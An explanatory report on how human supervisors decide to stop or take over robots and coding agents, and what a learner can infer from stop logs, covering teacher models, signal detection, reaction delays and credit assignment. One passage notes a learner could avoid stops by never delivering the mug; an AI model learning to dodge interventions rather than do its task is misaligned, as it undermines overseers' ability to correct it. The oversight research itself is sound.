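# Human stop signals as data for AI systems: how supervisors decide to interrupt, and what a learner can infer from it

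## The setting: a person, a running system and a stop button

Many AI systems work while a person watches and can stop them. For example, a technician may stand beside a robot arm with a stop button within reach, or a programmer may watch an automated assistant edit files and interrupt it with a key. This supervision is mainly meant to keep mistakes from doing damage, but the software can also record what the system was doing each time the person stepped in. Engineers can then train the system on these records so that it gives people less reason to intervene. This report calls the person the supervisor and the system being trained the learner.

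Learning from stop signals belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a family of methods in which people's reactions to a system's behaviour replace a hand-written measure of success. In the best-known form, people compare two outputs of a language model and pick the better one. Pressing a stop button is different because the person does it unprompted, while the system is working, and may be thinking about the machine rather than about teaching it.

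Suppose a robot arm moves mugs from a table to a shelf while a supervisor watches with an emergency stop button. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, covers what the button does physically. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, the standard generally requires a stop of category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment. A category 0 stop cuts the machine's power at once. In a category 1 stop, the control system brings the machine to a standstill before cutting the power. The standard makes an exception where keeping the power on prevents further hazards, as it might for an arm that would otherwise drop a heavy load.

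The software counterpart is a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit the files of a programming project and run commands. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the Escape key stops the current response or tool call (a single operation, such as one edit) partway through, and the agent keeps the work done so far (Claude Code documentation, *Interactive mode*). *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, gives an example of an interruption. A user asked for an update to a README, the text file that introduces a project, but the agent began to run installation commands instead. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

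### States, actions, rewards

Reinforcement learning uses the same terms for both cases. The state, *s*, is the situation at a given moment, such as the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the mug and shelf, or the project's files and the conversation so far. An action, *a*, is what the system does next. The designer decides how much behaviour counts as one action. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) discusses a household robot whose actions could be motor commands to single joints or whole operations such as picking up an object. The policy, π, is the rule the system uses to choose actions, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that it chooses *a* in state *s*. An episode is one run from start to finish.

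The reward, *r*(*s*, *a*), is a number for how good it is to take action *a* in state *s*. The value of a state, or of an action taken in it, is the total future reward to expect from there on. Later rewards usually count for less, which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 expresses:

value = expected sum of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Training aims at a policy with high value, but in the mug example nobody has written down the reward function *r*. It would have to cover speed, spilt coffee, scratched wood and the owner's views on where mugs belong. Metz and colleagues observe that in many practical problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, therefore assume an unknown reward and a supervisor who knows the best policy but communicates only through an emergency stop.

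### Stops, takeovers, approvals and ratings

A stop is a yes-or-no signal. The learner can conclude from it that the supervisor did not want the behaviour to continue, but little else. If the supervisor halts the arm 10 cm from the shelf, they may have wanted a slower approach, a higher one or a different shelf.

In a takeover, the supervisor also acts in the system's place for a while, for example by steering the arm around the edge of the shelf with a joystick. "Intervention" covers both stops and takeovers. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways of learning from a takeover. The learner can treat the intervention itself as evidence that the preceding behaviour was poor, or it can learn from the alternative the person then demonstrated.

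The action a person takes after interrupting is not always good. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports a study in which eight people familiar with the remote control of robots supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. The researchers compared the value of each human action with that of the robot's own action in the same situation, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. The human action had the higher value in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. These percentages don't measure how much better the human actions were, so a few large improvements could still make the takeovers worthwhile, but a learner that copied every takeover would copy many mistakes.

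When a system needs approval before an action, it proposes the action, waits, and goes ahead only if the person agrees. Claude Code has permission dialogs of this kind, and the user can switch between several permission modes with a key combination. A learner can tie each answer to one named action, and it gets a record of consent as well as refusal. But a refused action never runs, so nobody sees its result. The system chooses when to ask for approval, whereas the person chooses when to stop it. Metz and colleagues call feedback reactive when a person gives it on request and proactive when the person volunteers it. Designers know how the system selected the cases for reactive feedback, but the learner has to guess how the person selected the cases for proactive feedback.

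Someone who rates a run after it is over has seen how it ended, which the person at the stop button never does. But a low rating for a ten-minute run doesn't identify which of its many actions were at fault. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which earlier actions feedback should count against. A stop narrows the search because the action at fault normally came before it.

Researchers who study coding agents separate interruptions from complaints in much the same way. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that simulates users from recorded sessions, labels a message "interrupted" if the person stopped the agent before it finished its turn, and "corrected" if the person objects that the agent got something wrong and wants it fixed. It uses "redirected" when the person changes the approach because of what the agent did. The first label depends only on timing and the other two on what the person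 wrote, so an interruption can be recorded without any stated objection, as in the README session, where the user just asked again.

The surveys differ on how to classify a stop among these forms of feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues class the emergency stop as implicit feedback on a single run, because the supervisor judges one episode without comparing it with another and presses the button as a side effect of ordinary use. They call the intent behind it "literal", meaning that the person is pursuing a good result directly and not trying to convey a lesson. Metz and colleagues class feedback through buttons as explicit, because the press is deliberate and can be turned into a number without further interpretation. Both descriptions fit the arm, since the supervisor presses the button deliberately but not in order to teach. The lack of intent to teach matters more for a learner, because a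 supervisor who presses to save a mug has no reason to time the press for the learner's benefit.

Kaufmann and colleagues also think stops are too rare and carry too little information to teach a reward function on their own, and would use them only to supplement other feedback. The method of Pronovost and colleagues is consistent with this view, since it starts with an already trained policy, often one trained on demonstrations, and uses stops to improve it.

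### The teacher model and the log

To learn anything from a stop, the learner needs an assumption about when the supervisor presses the button. That assumption is the teacher model. Let *e*ₜ be 1 if the supervisor intervenes at time *t* and 0 if not, and let *h*ₜ stand for everything that has happened so far, up to and including the current state and action. The teacher model is then a probability:

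*P*(*e*ₜ = 1 | *h*ₜ)

For their theory, Pronovost and colleagues simplify it to φ(*s*, *a*), a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the current state and action. This does not quite match how people behave. They react late, for example, so a press may be a response to something the arm did a moment earlier, and the researchers include such delays in their experiments. The version with the full history can represent late reactions, as well as a supervisor who loses patience after the third near miss, but the learner then has far more to estimate.

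Here are four rows of an invented log for the arm.

| Time (s) | State | Action | Intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0 | mug in gripper, 40 cm from shelf | forward at 20 cm/s | no |
| 12.5 | mug in gripper, 30 cm from shelf | forward at 20 cm/s | no |
| 13.0 | mug in gripper, 20 cm from shelf | forward at 20 cm/s | no |
| 13.5 | mug in gripper, 10 cm from shelf | forward at 20 cm/s | yes |

Pronovost and colleagues turn such rows into training data by storing the state, the action, the next state and a reward for each step. The reward is −1 if the supervisor stopped the system and 0 otherwise, and a stop ends the run. With γ = 0.9, the discounted totals from each row onwards are −0.729, −0.81, −0.9 and −1, so part of the penalty also falls on the earlier steps of the approach.

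The rows marked "no" are also data. Each records a silence, a moment when the supervisor could have intervened but did not, and a teacher model assigns probabilities to silences as well as stops. If the model assigns an intervention a probability of 0.02 in each of the first three rows and 0.6 in the last, the probability of this exact sequence is 0.98³ × 0.6, or about 0.56. A learner can compare that figure with a rival model's and prefer the model that gives the log a higher probability.

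The log does not record whether the supervisor was paying attention. The "no" at 12.5 seconds may come from a supervisor who watched the arm and was content, or from one who was reading a message. Metz and colleagues note that when commenting is optional, a learner can treat silence as agreement, but this only works if the person was looking. Their framework includes the person's condition, such as knowledge and exhaustion, and they criticise current methods for often leaving such context out.

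There is also no column for the reason. The supervisor may have worried that the mug would break, or a colleague may have needed the shelf. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a test for agents that operate websites, contains software cases of the second kind. In all its interruptions, the user changes the request by adding details, correcting their own mistake, or withdrawing a condition. The agent may have done nothing wrong before the interruption, but a learner that scores every stop as −1 would still penalize it. A language model wrote these interruptions for the test, so they don't show how common such faultless stops are among real users.

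Finally, the log doesn't record what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. At 13.5 seconds, the arm would have reached the shelf in another half second at its current speed. Its policy might have slowed it over the last 5 cm, but the run ended before anyone could see. More generally, Kaufmann and colleagues point out that when a person corrects a run afterwards, the uncorrected run is available for comparison, but when a person intervenes during a run, one can only estimate how it would have continued.

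### Preventing harm and teaching

A stop can prevent immediate harm and teach the learner something it can use later. Kaufmann and colleagues regard prevention as the primary purpose of emergency stops, and any information about correct behaviour as only implicit. But the two purposes require different stopping habits from the supervisor.

Stopping early helps prevent harm. Suppose the supervisor presses whenever there seems to be a one-in-ten chance that the arm will hit something. This threshold, meaning how bad things must look before the supervisor intervenes, is sensible because a needless halt wastes a few seconds while a collision may injure someone. If the supervisor's estimates are right and every press comes at exactly that level of risk, about nine stops in ten will be false alarms, where the arm would not have hit anything. All ten are logged as −1. A learner that treats each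 one as proof of a mistake will learn to avoid a good deal of harmless behaviour, possibly including any approach to the shelf. A learner whose teacher model allows for the supervisor's caution can instead interpret each press as "a risk of about one in ten", which is correct every time.

A supervisor who stopped the arm only to teach it would act differently. They might give it a plastic mug, let the mug touch the shelf, and press the button at the moment of contact, so that the outcome is certain and the stop comes soon after the mistake. That would be reckless if the mug held hot coffee or someone's hand were on the shelf. The supervisor might also stop the arm at every small detour. The learner could infer a good deal about the preferred route from these stops, but they would prevent no harm, and moving the mugs would take much longer.

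How much the purposes conflict depends on the consequences of stopping late. In Claude Code, pressing Escape twice opens a way to restore the code to an earlier point, so a user who is unsure about an edit can let the agent finish and then judge the result. But restoring the code doesn't undo an email that the agent has already sent.

Systems that ask for help can have a related problem, because they may not ask when a person is in danger. The survey *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, a method that calls on a human when the robot's situation is unfamiliar or its estimated probability of failing the task is high. In a study, ten participants played a memory-card game while supervising simulated robots that inserted pegs into holes. Compared with the next-best methods, ThriftyDAgger improved both the robots' task completion and the participants' performance at the game, while burdening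 the participants less. But its risk estimate covers task failure, not physical harm, and a robot could be on course to insert the peg correctly with someone's finger in the way. The survey therefore treats human takeover as an addition to physical safety mechanisms rather than a replacement for them.

The learner usually has to guess which purpose the supervisor had in mind. Kaufmann and colleagues discuss work by Milli and Dragan, who argue that people who mean to teach may act differently from people who are simply trying to get a good result (the literal intent). Milli and Dragan also found learners that assume the literal intent can infer the reward better, even when the person is teaching. Assuming the literal intent is therefore a reasonable default for a stop button, where that intent is also the more likely one.

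## How a person decides to stop a machine

A supervisor who presses the stop button has noticed something about the machine's behaviour, judged what it would lead to, and decided that the danger justified an interruption. This may take less than a second and feel like a single reaction, but each step can go wrong. One supervisor is reading a message and doesn't notice that the machine's arm is moving too fast. Another sees the speed but doesn't know that the arm always slows down near the shelf. A third understands the danger but hesitates because the last halt held up the whole workshop.

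### Noticing

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight that describes monitoring as a search for cues, meaning any information that suggests a risk or a fault. The supervisor gathers cues until the evidence seems to justify stepping in. This works only if a cue reaches the supervisor early enough and the supervisor notices it and interprets it correctly. An interface can hide a cue, and some cues appear too late for anyone to act on them before the failure.

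People depend heavily on obvious cues. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code was wrong but passed the checks, which participants had been warned covered only basic functionality. Participants readily identified the visible failures but found and fixed the hidden error in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The agent finished its edit before anyone judged it, so the study measures whether people notice a fault, not whether they interrupt the agent.

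Participants were usually confident in solutions that still contained the hidden error, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 such tasks. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on these tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error. When they caught the error, they also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading and thinking. Beginners caught 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers caught 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

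Faults are harder to notice when they are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes vigilance research, which has found that people miss more signals as the signals become rarer and the watch grows longer. The decline over time is called the vigilance decrement. Automation complacency is a related problem, in which people check a system less because it usually works. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of automation* (1983), which *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) lists as a classic study, that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, and erodes the skill they need for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the same argument to coding agents. Users who seldom need to step in lose track of what the system is doing, yet must be ready to understand it quickly when something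 goes wrong.

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom described checking a system's work at first and then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing well. Their experiment suggests this may happen quickly. Participants caught a hidden error in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. However, those 11 tasks came from only six people, and over the whole experiment participants caught about the same share of hidden errors before the visible failure (39%) as after it (40%). The results are therefore only weak evidence that a failure makes people more careful for a few minutes.

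If vigilance does fall in this way, a supervisor's silence in the third hour of a trouble-free shift is weaker evidence of good behaviour than silence in the first few minutes, even though both appear in the log as "no".

### Judging what will follow

A supervisor who notices that a robot arm is moving fast must still predict what it will do. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), a paper on training robots from interventions, gives the example of a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is likely to step in because they expect the robot to hit the jar. This expectation comes from their mental model of the robot, which may be wrong. They also have to decide before seeing the robot's next action, since a robot can't realistically announce every movement and wait for an answer. Recent events also affect the prediction. Participants in the *Q-OIL* study, for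 example, tended to step in when the robot's progress had stalled for a while, and were much less likely to do so after a single poor action.

Experience changes these predictions. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a robot that cleared three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The researchers first had 222 online participants watch videos of the robot and rate their trust in it after each object. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and people with more trust lost more of it after a failure. Participants who trusted the robot more intervened less, particularly when it reached for the glass.

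The researchers then compared two robots that never failed. One had no model of trust and started with the glass, the object with the highest reward. The other had a model of how trust develops, so it started with the bottles and left the glass until last. In an online experiment with 201 participants, people intervened 31% less often on the glass and 54% less often on the can when the robot started with the bottles. With a real robot and 20 participants, the reductions were 71% for the glass and 100% for the can.

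Every intervention in these two experiments was unnecessary, because the robot would have succeeded each time. The robot's way of lifting the glass was equally risky in both conditions, but people intervened more often when they hadn't yet seen it lift anything else. A learner that treated each intervention as evidence against the lifting motion would rate the same motion differently in the two conditions.

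There is stronger evidence that the order in which the robot picked up the objects had an effect than that trust explains it. Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to early successes affecting trust more than later ones. In the earlier data, a model of people's choices that included trust fitted only slightly better than one that left it out, despite having more adjustable parameters.

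### Weighing a needless stop against a missed one

Suppose the supervisor puts the probability of harm at *p* if they do nothing. Let *C*_harm be the cost of that harm, and *C*_needless the cost of stopping when no harm would have followed. Assume that a stop averts the harm, and that its own cost is negligible when it does. The expected costs are then:

expected cost of letting the system continue = *p* × *C*_harm

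expected cost of stopping = (1 − *p*) × *C*_needless

Stopping is the cheaper choice when *p* × *C*_harm is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*_needless. Moving all the terms with *p* to one side and dividing gives the threshold:

*p* > *C*_needless / (*C*_needless + *C*_harm)

If a needless halt counts as a loss of 1 and a collision as a loss of 99, the threshold is 1/100, so stopping is better when the risk of collision is above 1%. Across 100 situations that each carry a 1% risk, always stopping leads to 99 needless halts on average and never stopping leads to one collision, so the total loss is 99 either way. At a risk of 3%, stopping is clearly better, even though no harm would have followed in 97 of 100 such cases. The one-in-ten threshold in the mug example would suit a supervisor who considers a collision nine times as bad as a needless halt.

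The threshold rises if the stop might not work. If stopping averts the harm only half the time, its benefit is halved, so 49.5 replaces 99 in the formula and the threshold becomes about 2%. A supervisor who thinks it is already too late may therefore reasonably not press the button, even at a risk that would have made them press it a second earlier.

*C*_harm depends on the situation. Korkmaz and Bıyık note that people are less likely to step in if the jar is plastic, since the robot can do less damage. Their model also includes the effort of intervening. Where stepping in is difficult, people do it only if they expect to act much better than the robot, and where it takes no effort they may do it all the time. An employer can also discourage stops. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting an AI system's output quickly. Each halt counts against a supervisor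 with such a target, while somebody else may suffer the harm, so the supervisor's threshold for stopping can be much higher than the one the injured person would have chosen.

The thresholds for taking over in the table-clearing task follow from the points that Chen and colleagues announced to participants. The team scored 3 if the robot cleared the glass, −9 if it broke the glass, and 0 if the person took over. Taking over therefore scored better on average only when the chance of failure was above 3/12, or 25%. For the can, with 2 points for success and −4 for failure, the threshold was one third. Dropping a bottle carried no penalty, so taking over could never score better than letting the robot try. In line with these thresholds, participants intervened most on the glass and least on the bottles.

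However, points are a mild incentive. The online participants received a dollar for completing the study, and the glass broke only on video. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a 2025 study of how manipulative websites affect web agents, the supervisors also watched a recording and skipped tasks to show they disagreed with the agent's actions. Neither study can show where people would set the threshold if someone might get hurt.

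### When parents take over

A person may take over for a reason that has little to do with danger, such as the learner taking too long. *When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) models this decision for parents who watch a young child struggle with a task. In the model, the child makes one attempt per second and has the same chance of success each time. The parent doesn't know that chance and lowers their estimate of it after every failed attempt. Each further second of waiting lowers the parent's total reward by *r*_c. If the child succeeds alone, the parent receives *r*_success, which is higher than the reward for taking over, *r*_takeover, because the child has learned something or gained confidence.

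One more attempt is worth its cost as long as the estimated chance of success, multiplied by *r*_success − *r*_takeover, is at least *r*_c. The parent therefore takes over when

estimated chance of success in the next second < *r*_c / (*r*_success − *r*_takeover)

Looking one second ahead is enough here, since further failures can only lower the estimate.

Suppose the parent starts with an estimate of 1/10 and lowers it to 1/(10 + *n*) after *n* failures. If each second of waiting lowers the parent's payoff by 0.05 and the child's own success is worth 1 more than a takeover, the parent steps in after the 11th failure, when the estimate has dropped to 1/21. If the child's success is worth 2 more, the parent waits until the 31st, even though the child's ability and the parent's estimate of it after each failure are the same in both cases.

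To test the model, the researchers asked 60 parents to sit with their four- or five-year-old while the child put on hockey gear, which involved 11 subtasks, such as fastening the straps of a shin guard. The researchers had already timed 20 other children on each subtask to find out how hard it was. Half the parents read a note that presented getting dressed as a way for children to learn life skills, and the other half read one that said getting dressed would help the child engage with the museum where the study took place.

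Parents took over more on harder subtasks (regression coefficient 0.47) and less when they rated their child as more capable (−1.06) or had read the note about learning (−0.47). All three effects were statistically significant. Difficulty had no detectable effect on parents who considered their child highly skilled. The model reproduced these patterns after the researchers fitted two of its parameters to the data, and versions that left out the parent's beliefs or the subtask's difficulty missed some of them. One weakness is that parents rated their child's ability only after the session, so some may have given a lower rating because they had just done much of the task themselves.

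*Pointing out learning opportunities reduces overparenting* (2024) gives some support for the effect of the note. The 77 parents surveyed reported taking over less on tasks they considered better opportunities to learn. A supervisor who knows that a robot is in training might likewise let it struggle for longer than they would a finished product. But few people care about a robot's development the way parents care about their children's, so the effect could be much weaker with robots.

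### Hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory separates how well a supervisor can recognize a fault from how readily they stop. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives a compact version. An observer receives some amount of evidence and reports a signal whenever it exceeds a threshold. For a supervisor, a hit is a stop in an episode with a fault, meaning one that would end in harm without the stop. The hit rate *H* is the share of faulty episodes that the supervisor stops, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of fault-free episodes that they stop. Two quantities follow from these rates:

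sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A high *d*′ means that faulty and fault-free episodes look very different to the supervisor. A high *c* means that the supervisor wants a lot of evidence before stopping the machine. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the same framework for people who check AI systems for errors, and call the tendency to report an error "response bias". Labels vary between papers. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice from an AI system, so a high hit rate there suggests a willingness to follow the system's advice.

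Suppose faults occur in 1% of episodes, and the supervisor has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 episodes, the supervisor stops 90 of the 100 with faults and 495 of the 9,900 without. Only about 15% of the 585 stops therefore involve a fault. Most stops are false alarms, even though the supervisor is good at the job, because fault-free episodes are so much more common. The absence of a stop is a far more reliable signal here, since only 10 of the 9,415 uninterrupted episodes contain a fault.

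This supervisor has a *d*′ of about 2.93 and a *c* of 0.18. The next table keeps *d*′ and the 1% fault rate fixed and changes only the criterion. The last column uses the earlier costs of 1 for a needless stop and 99 for a missed fault.

| Criterion *c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Stops that involve a fault | Cost per 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 97.5% | 16.8% | 6% | about 1,910 |
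| 0 | 92.8% | 7.2% | 12% | about 1,420 |
| 0.18 | 90% | 5% | 15% | 1,485 |
| 1 | 67.8% | 0.7% | 50% | about 3,250 |

The supervisor with *c* = 0 has the lowest cost and stops whenever the probability of a fault, given the evidence, is above 1%, the threshold given by the cost formula. About 88% of this supervisor's stops are false alarms. Half of the stops by the supervisor in the last row involve a fault, but that supervisor lets through 32 faults in 10,000 episodes instead of 7 and has more than twice the cost. An engineer who asked supervisors to stop only when they were sure would get data with fewer false alarms, but there would be more collisions.

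Fatigue can change the meaning of the record in a different way. If the original supervisor's hit rate fell from 90% to 60% while the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, the supervisor would miss 40 faults in 10,000 episodes instead of 10, making faults about four times as common among the episodes without a stop. The number of stops would drop only from 585 to 555, so the supervisor's decline would be hard to detect from the stop rate alone.

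Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which episodes contained a fault. This is easy when the fault is a broken mug. Langer and colleagues also apply the theory to unfair decisions, but this requires choosing a standard of fairness first. A stop that counts as a hit under one standard can be a false alarm under another.

A supervisor's decision to stop a machine can be correct by luck. For example, a generally suspicious checker can reject a faulty recommendation without having found the fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations, therefore records whether the checker named the requirement that the recommendation violated. If a log of stops doesn't include reasons, a learner can't tell from it whether the supervisor noticed the fault or was just lucky.

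### What a single stop says

When the supervisor stops the mug arm at 13.5 seconds, the safest inference is that their estimate of the risk had crossed their own threshold. If that threshold was 1%, the arm may have looked only slightly less safe than usual, but if it was 25%, the supervisor believed the danger was serious. A learner that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether the supervisor was cautious and judged the risk correctly or was relaxed and badly overestimated it.

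A supervisor who estimates the risk accurately and has a sensible threshold may still stop a machine that has chosen the best available action. Suppose every route to the shelf passes over someone's laptop, and the arm has chosen the safest one, with a 2% risk of a spill. A supervisor with a threshold of 1% is right to stop it and move the laptop. But if the learner takes the stop to mean that the route was a mistake, it may try a riskier one next time.

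## Delay: which action does a stop refer to?

When a supervisor presses a stop button, the software logs the press with whatever the machine was doing at that instant, but the supervisor may have objected to something else. Many stops come late because people need time to react. Supervisors can also foresee trouble and stop the machine before it has done anything wrong.

Even a short delay can mislead a learner about which action prompted a stop. Suppose the mug arm's software records 10 steps a second, the arm moves at 20 cm/s, and the supervisor takes 0.8 seconds to react. The press at 13.5 seconds, with the mug 10 cm from the shelf, was then a response to what the arm did 8 steps earlier, at 12.7 seconds, when the mug was 26 cm away. A learner that looks only at the last row may conclude that 10 cm is too close, even though the supervisor wanted the arm to slow down much earlier.

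### How late stops come

Road tests of self-driving cars provide some of the best measurements of how long supervisors take to respond. California requires companies that test such cars to report disengagements, meaning switches to manual driving because the system detected a failure or because the driver had to take over for safety. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015. After the system announced a failure, test drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to take control of Google's cars (165 cases) and 0.84 seconds to take control of Mercedes-Benz's (487 cases). The times varied more at Mercedes-Benz, with a standard deviation of 0.90 seconds compared with 0.53 at Google. If both sets of times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, the slowest 5% took more than about 1.8 seconds at Google and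 2.4 seconds at Mercedes-Benz. For a system that takes a step every 0.1 seconds, those delays are 18 and 24 steps, compared with an average of about 8.

A supervisor with a stop button will often be slower than the drivers in these tests. Timing started at the alert, so the results leave out how long it takes to notice a problem. The drivers also had formal training and were supposed to stay attentive throughout.

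Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies, almost all in driving simulators, of how quickly drivers resume control after an alert or a critical event on the road. The studies reported 520 mean times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. The longest came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown. In studies that compared the two directly, drivers without an alert took 0.58 seconds longer than drivers with one. Adding that 0.58 seconds to the 0.83 seconds from Google's tests would put the cause about 14 steps before the stop, but the settings differ too much for this to be more than a rough guide. A supervisor's delay could be shorter, because a supervisor can keep a finger on the button, whereas the drivers in the meta-analysis had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals.

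The delay also varies with the situation. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds, and drivers were one second faster on their second takeover. A learner that assumes the same delay for every stop will tend to look too far back after an emergency and not far enough after a minor fault. Delays were also less predictable in the slower conditions, since the variation between drivers rose with the mean (correlation 0.82).

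*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a newer review of 100 articles, warns against designing for the average driver, because a substantial minority need much longer to take over. It cites data on 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. It also notes that researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some count it as complete when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button, and others wait for the first deliberate steering or braking. The first definition is closer to pressing a stop button.

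Delays may also grow as people come to trust a system. Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times rose with the number of miles a company's cars had driven, but the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.16. Mileage accounts for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times, so differences between one stop and the next are a bigger problem for a learner.

### Stops that come early

A supervisor can also press stop before the fault happens, so the log never contains it. If they realize 1.5 seconds before a collision that it is coming, and need 0.8 seconds to react, the stop comes 0.7 seconds, or 7 steps, before the collision would have happened. The log still contains the cue that alarmed the supervisor, 8 steps before the stop, but the arm's behaviour at that point may look harmless.

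Google reported 69 cases in which the driver took over unprompted and safe operation required it, then simulated what would have happened without the takeover. According to Dixit and colleagues, 13 of the 69 would have ended in a collision. The other 56 involved problems such as misreading a traffic light or failing to yield to a pedestrian. A learner that recognized only collisions as faults could not explain these 56 takeovers, even with a perfect simulator. The 69 cases include only takeovers that Google considered necessary for safety, but drivers were also told to take over whenever they felt the need, for example because the ride was uncomfortable.

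People also react faster when they expect trouble. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, drivers who could anticipate a request to take over responded 0.54 seconds sooner, although this figure comes from five studies at most. A supervisor who has seen the mug arm rush at the shelf five times may press as soon as it speeds up. If the learner still subtracts 0.8 seconds, it will attribute the stop to something the arm did before it sped up, such as the way it gripped the mug. To interpret early stops, the learner needs an assumption about how far ahead the supervisor looks. One of the models in the next section includes this as a parameter.

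### Blaming the wrong steps

The simplest way to learn from stops is to label the state at each stop "bad" and every other state "fine", and then train a classifier to tell them apart. With a delay of 8 steps, the state that caused the stop gets labelled "fine". If the arm swings towards a lamp and turns away again while the supervisor is reaching for the button, the classifier learns that turning away is bad and that swinging towards the lamp is fine. Collecting more stops doesn't help, because the same mistake occurs each time.

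Reinforcement learning handles the delay better because it also assigns some of the penalty to earlier actions. With a reward of −1 at the stop and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the cause 8 steps earlier receives 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, of the penalty. However, the seven harmless steps in between each receive more than the cause, from 0.93 to 0.99. A lower γ makes the imbalance worse. At 0.9, the cause's share drops to 0.43, while the last step before the stop gets 0.9.

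The learner can correct some of this misplaced blame by comparing actions. Once the supervisor has started to react, the stop will come whatever the arm does in those seven steps. But a slower movement at the step that caused the stop would have avoided it, and a learner with enough varied runs can detect this difference.

The comparison becomes unreliable when the same states also occur in runs without a fault. The arm's position doesn't show whether a press is coming, so the learner averages over both kinds of run and rates the last 20 cm before the shelf as somewhat dangerous, even for an arm that approaches slowly. Every mug must cross those 20 cm, so the arm could learn to avoid stops by never delivering a mug.

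### Marking a window or spreading the blame

Another option is to mark everything within a fixed time before a takeover as bad. Sirius, a framework in which robots learn from human takeovers while they work, uses such a rule, but the length of the window is hard to choose. Under the log-normal curves for the test drivers, a one-second window would miss the cause in about a quarter of cases at either company. A two-second window would miss it in about 4% of cases at Google and 8% at Mercedes-Benz, but it would contain 20 steps, most of them harmless. The learner loses little if it leaves those steps out of the behaviour it imitates, but if it learns to avoid them, it will also avoid a lot of good behaviour.

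In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone introduced a more gradual approach called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watches the learner and gives positive or negative feedback. The learner builds a model, Ĥ(*s*, *a*), that predicts this feedback for each action, and chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. According to the University of Texas at Austin's page on the framework, TAMER disregards how an action affects later states, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. TAMER therefore can't pass blame back to earlier actions the way ordinary reinforcement learning does, and needs a separate rule to match feedback to them.

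The rule uses a probability density *f*_delay(*x*), which describes how likely a delay of *x* seconds is. If the feedback arrives at time *t*_h, an action that lasted from *t*_start to *t*_end receives a share of the credit equal to the area under the curve between the two corresponding delays:

credit = ∫ *f*_delay(*x*) d*x*, from *x* = *t*_h − *t*_end to *x* = *t*_h − *t*_start

For example, the supervisor's delay might be 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 steps, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The action 8 steps before the stop then gets a credit of 0.4, the actions just before and after it get 0.2 each, and the action at the moment of the stop gets none.

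A survey of learning from human feedback, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), describes two ways to use these credits. In the aggregate version, each action gets its own label, which is the feedback multiplied by the credit. A stop worth −1 gives the action 8 steps back a label of −0.4, and if a second piece of feedback covers the same action, the learner adds the two shares. In the individual version, the learner keeps the original feedback as the label and compares it with a weighted sum of its predictions:

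error = −1 − Σ *cᵢ* Ĥ(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*)

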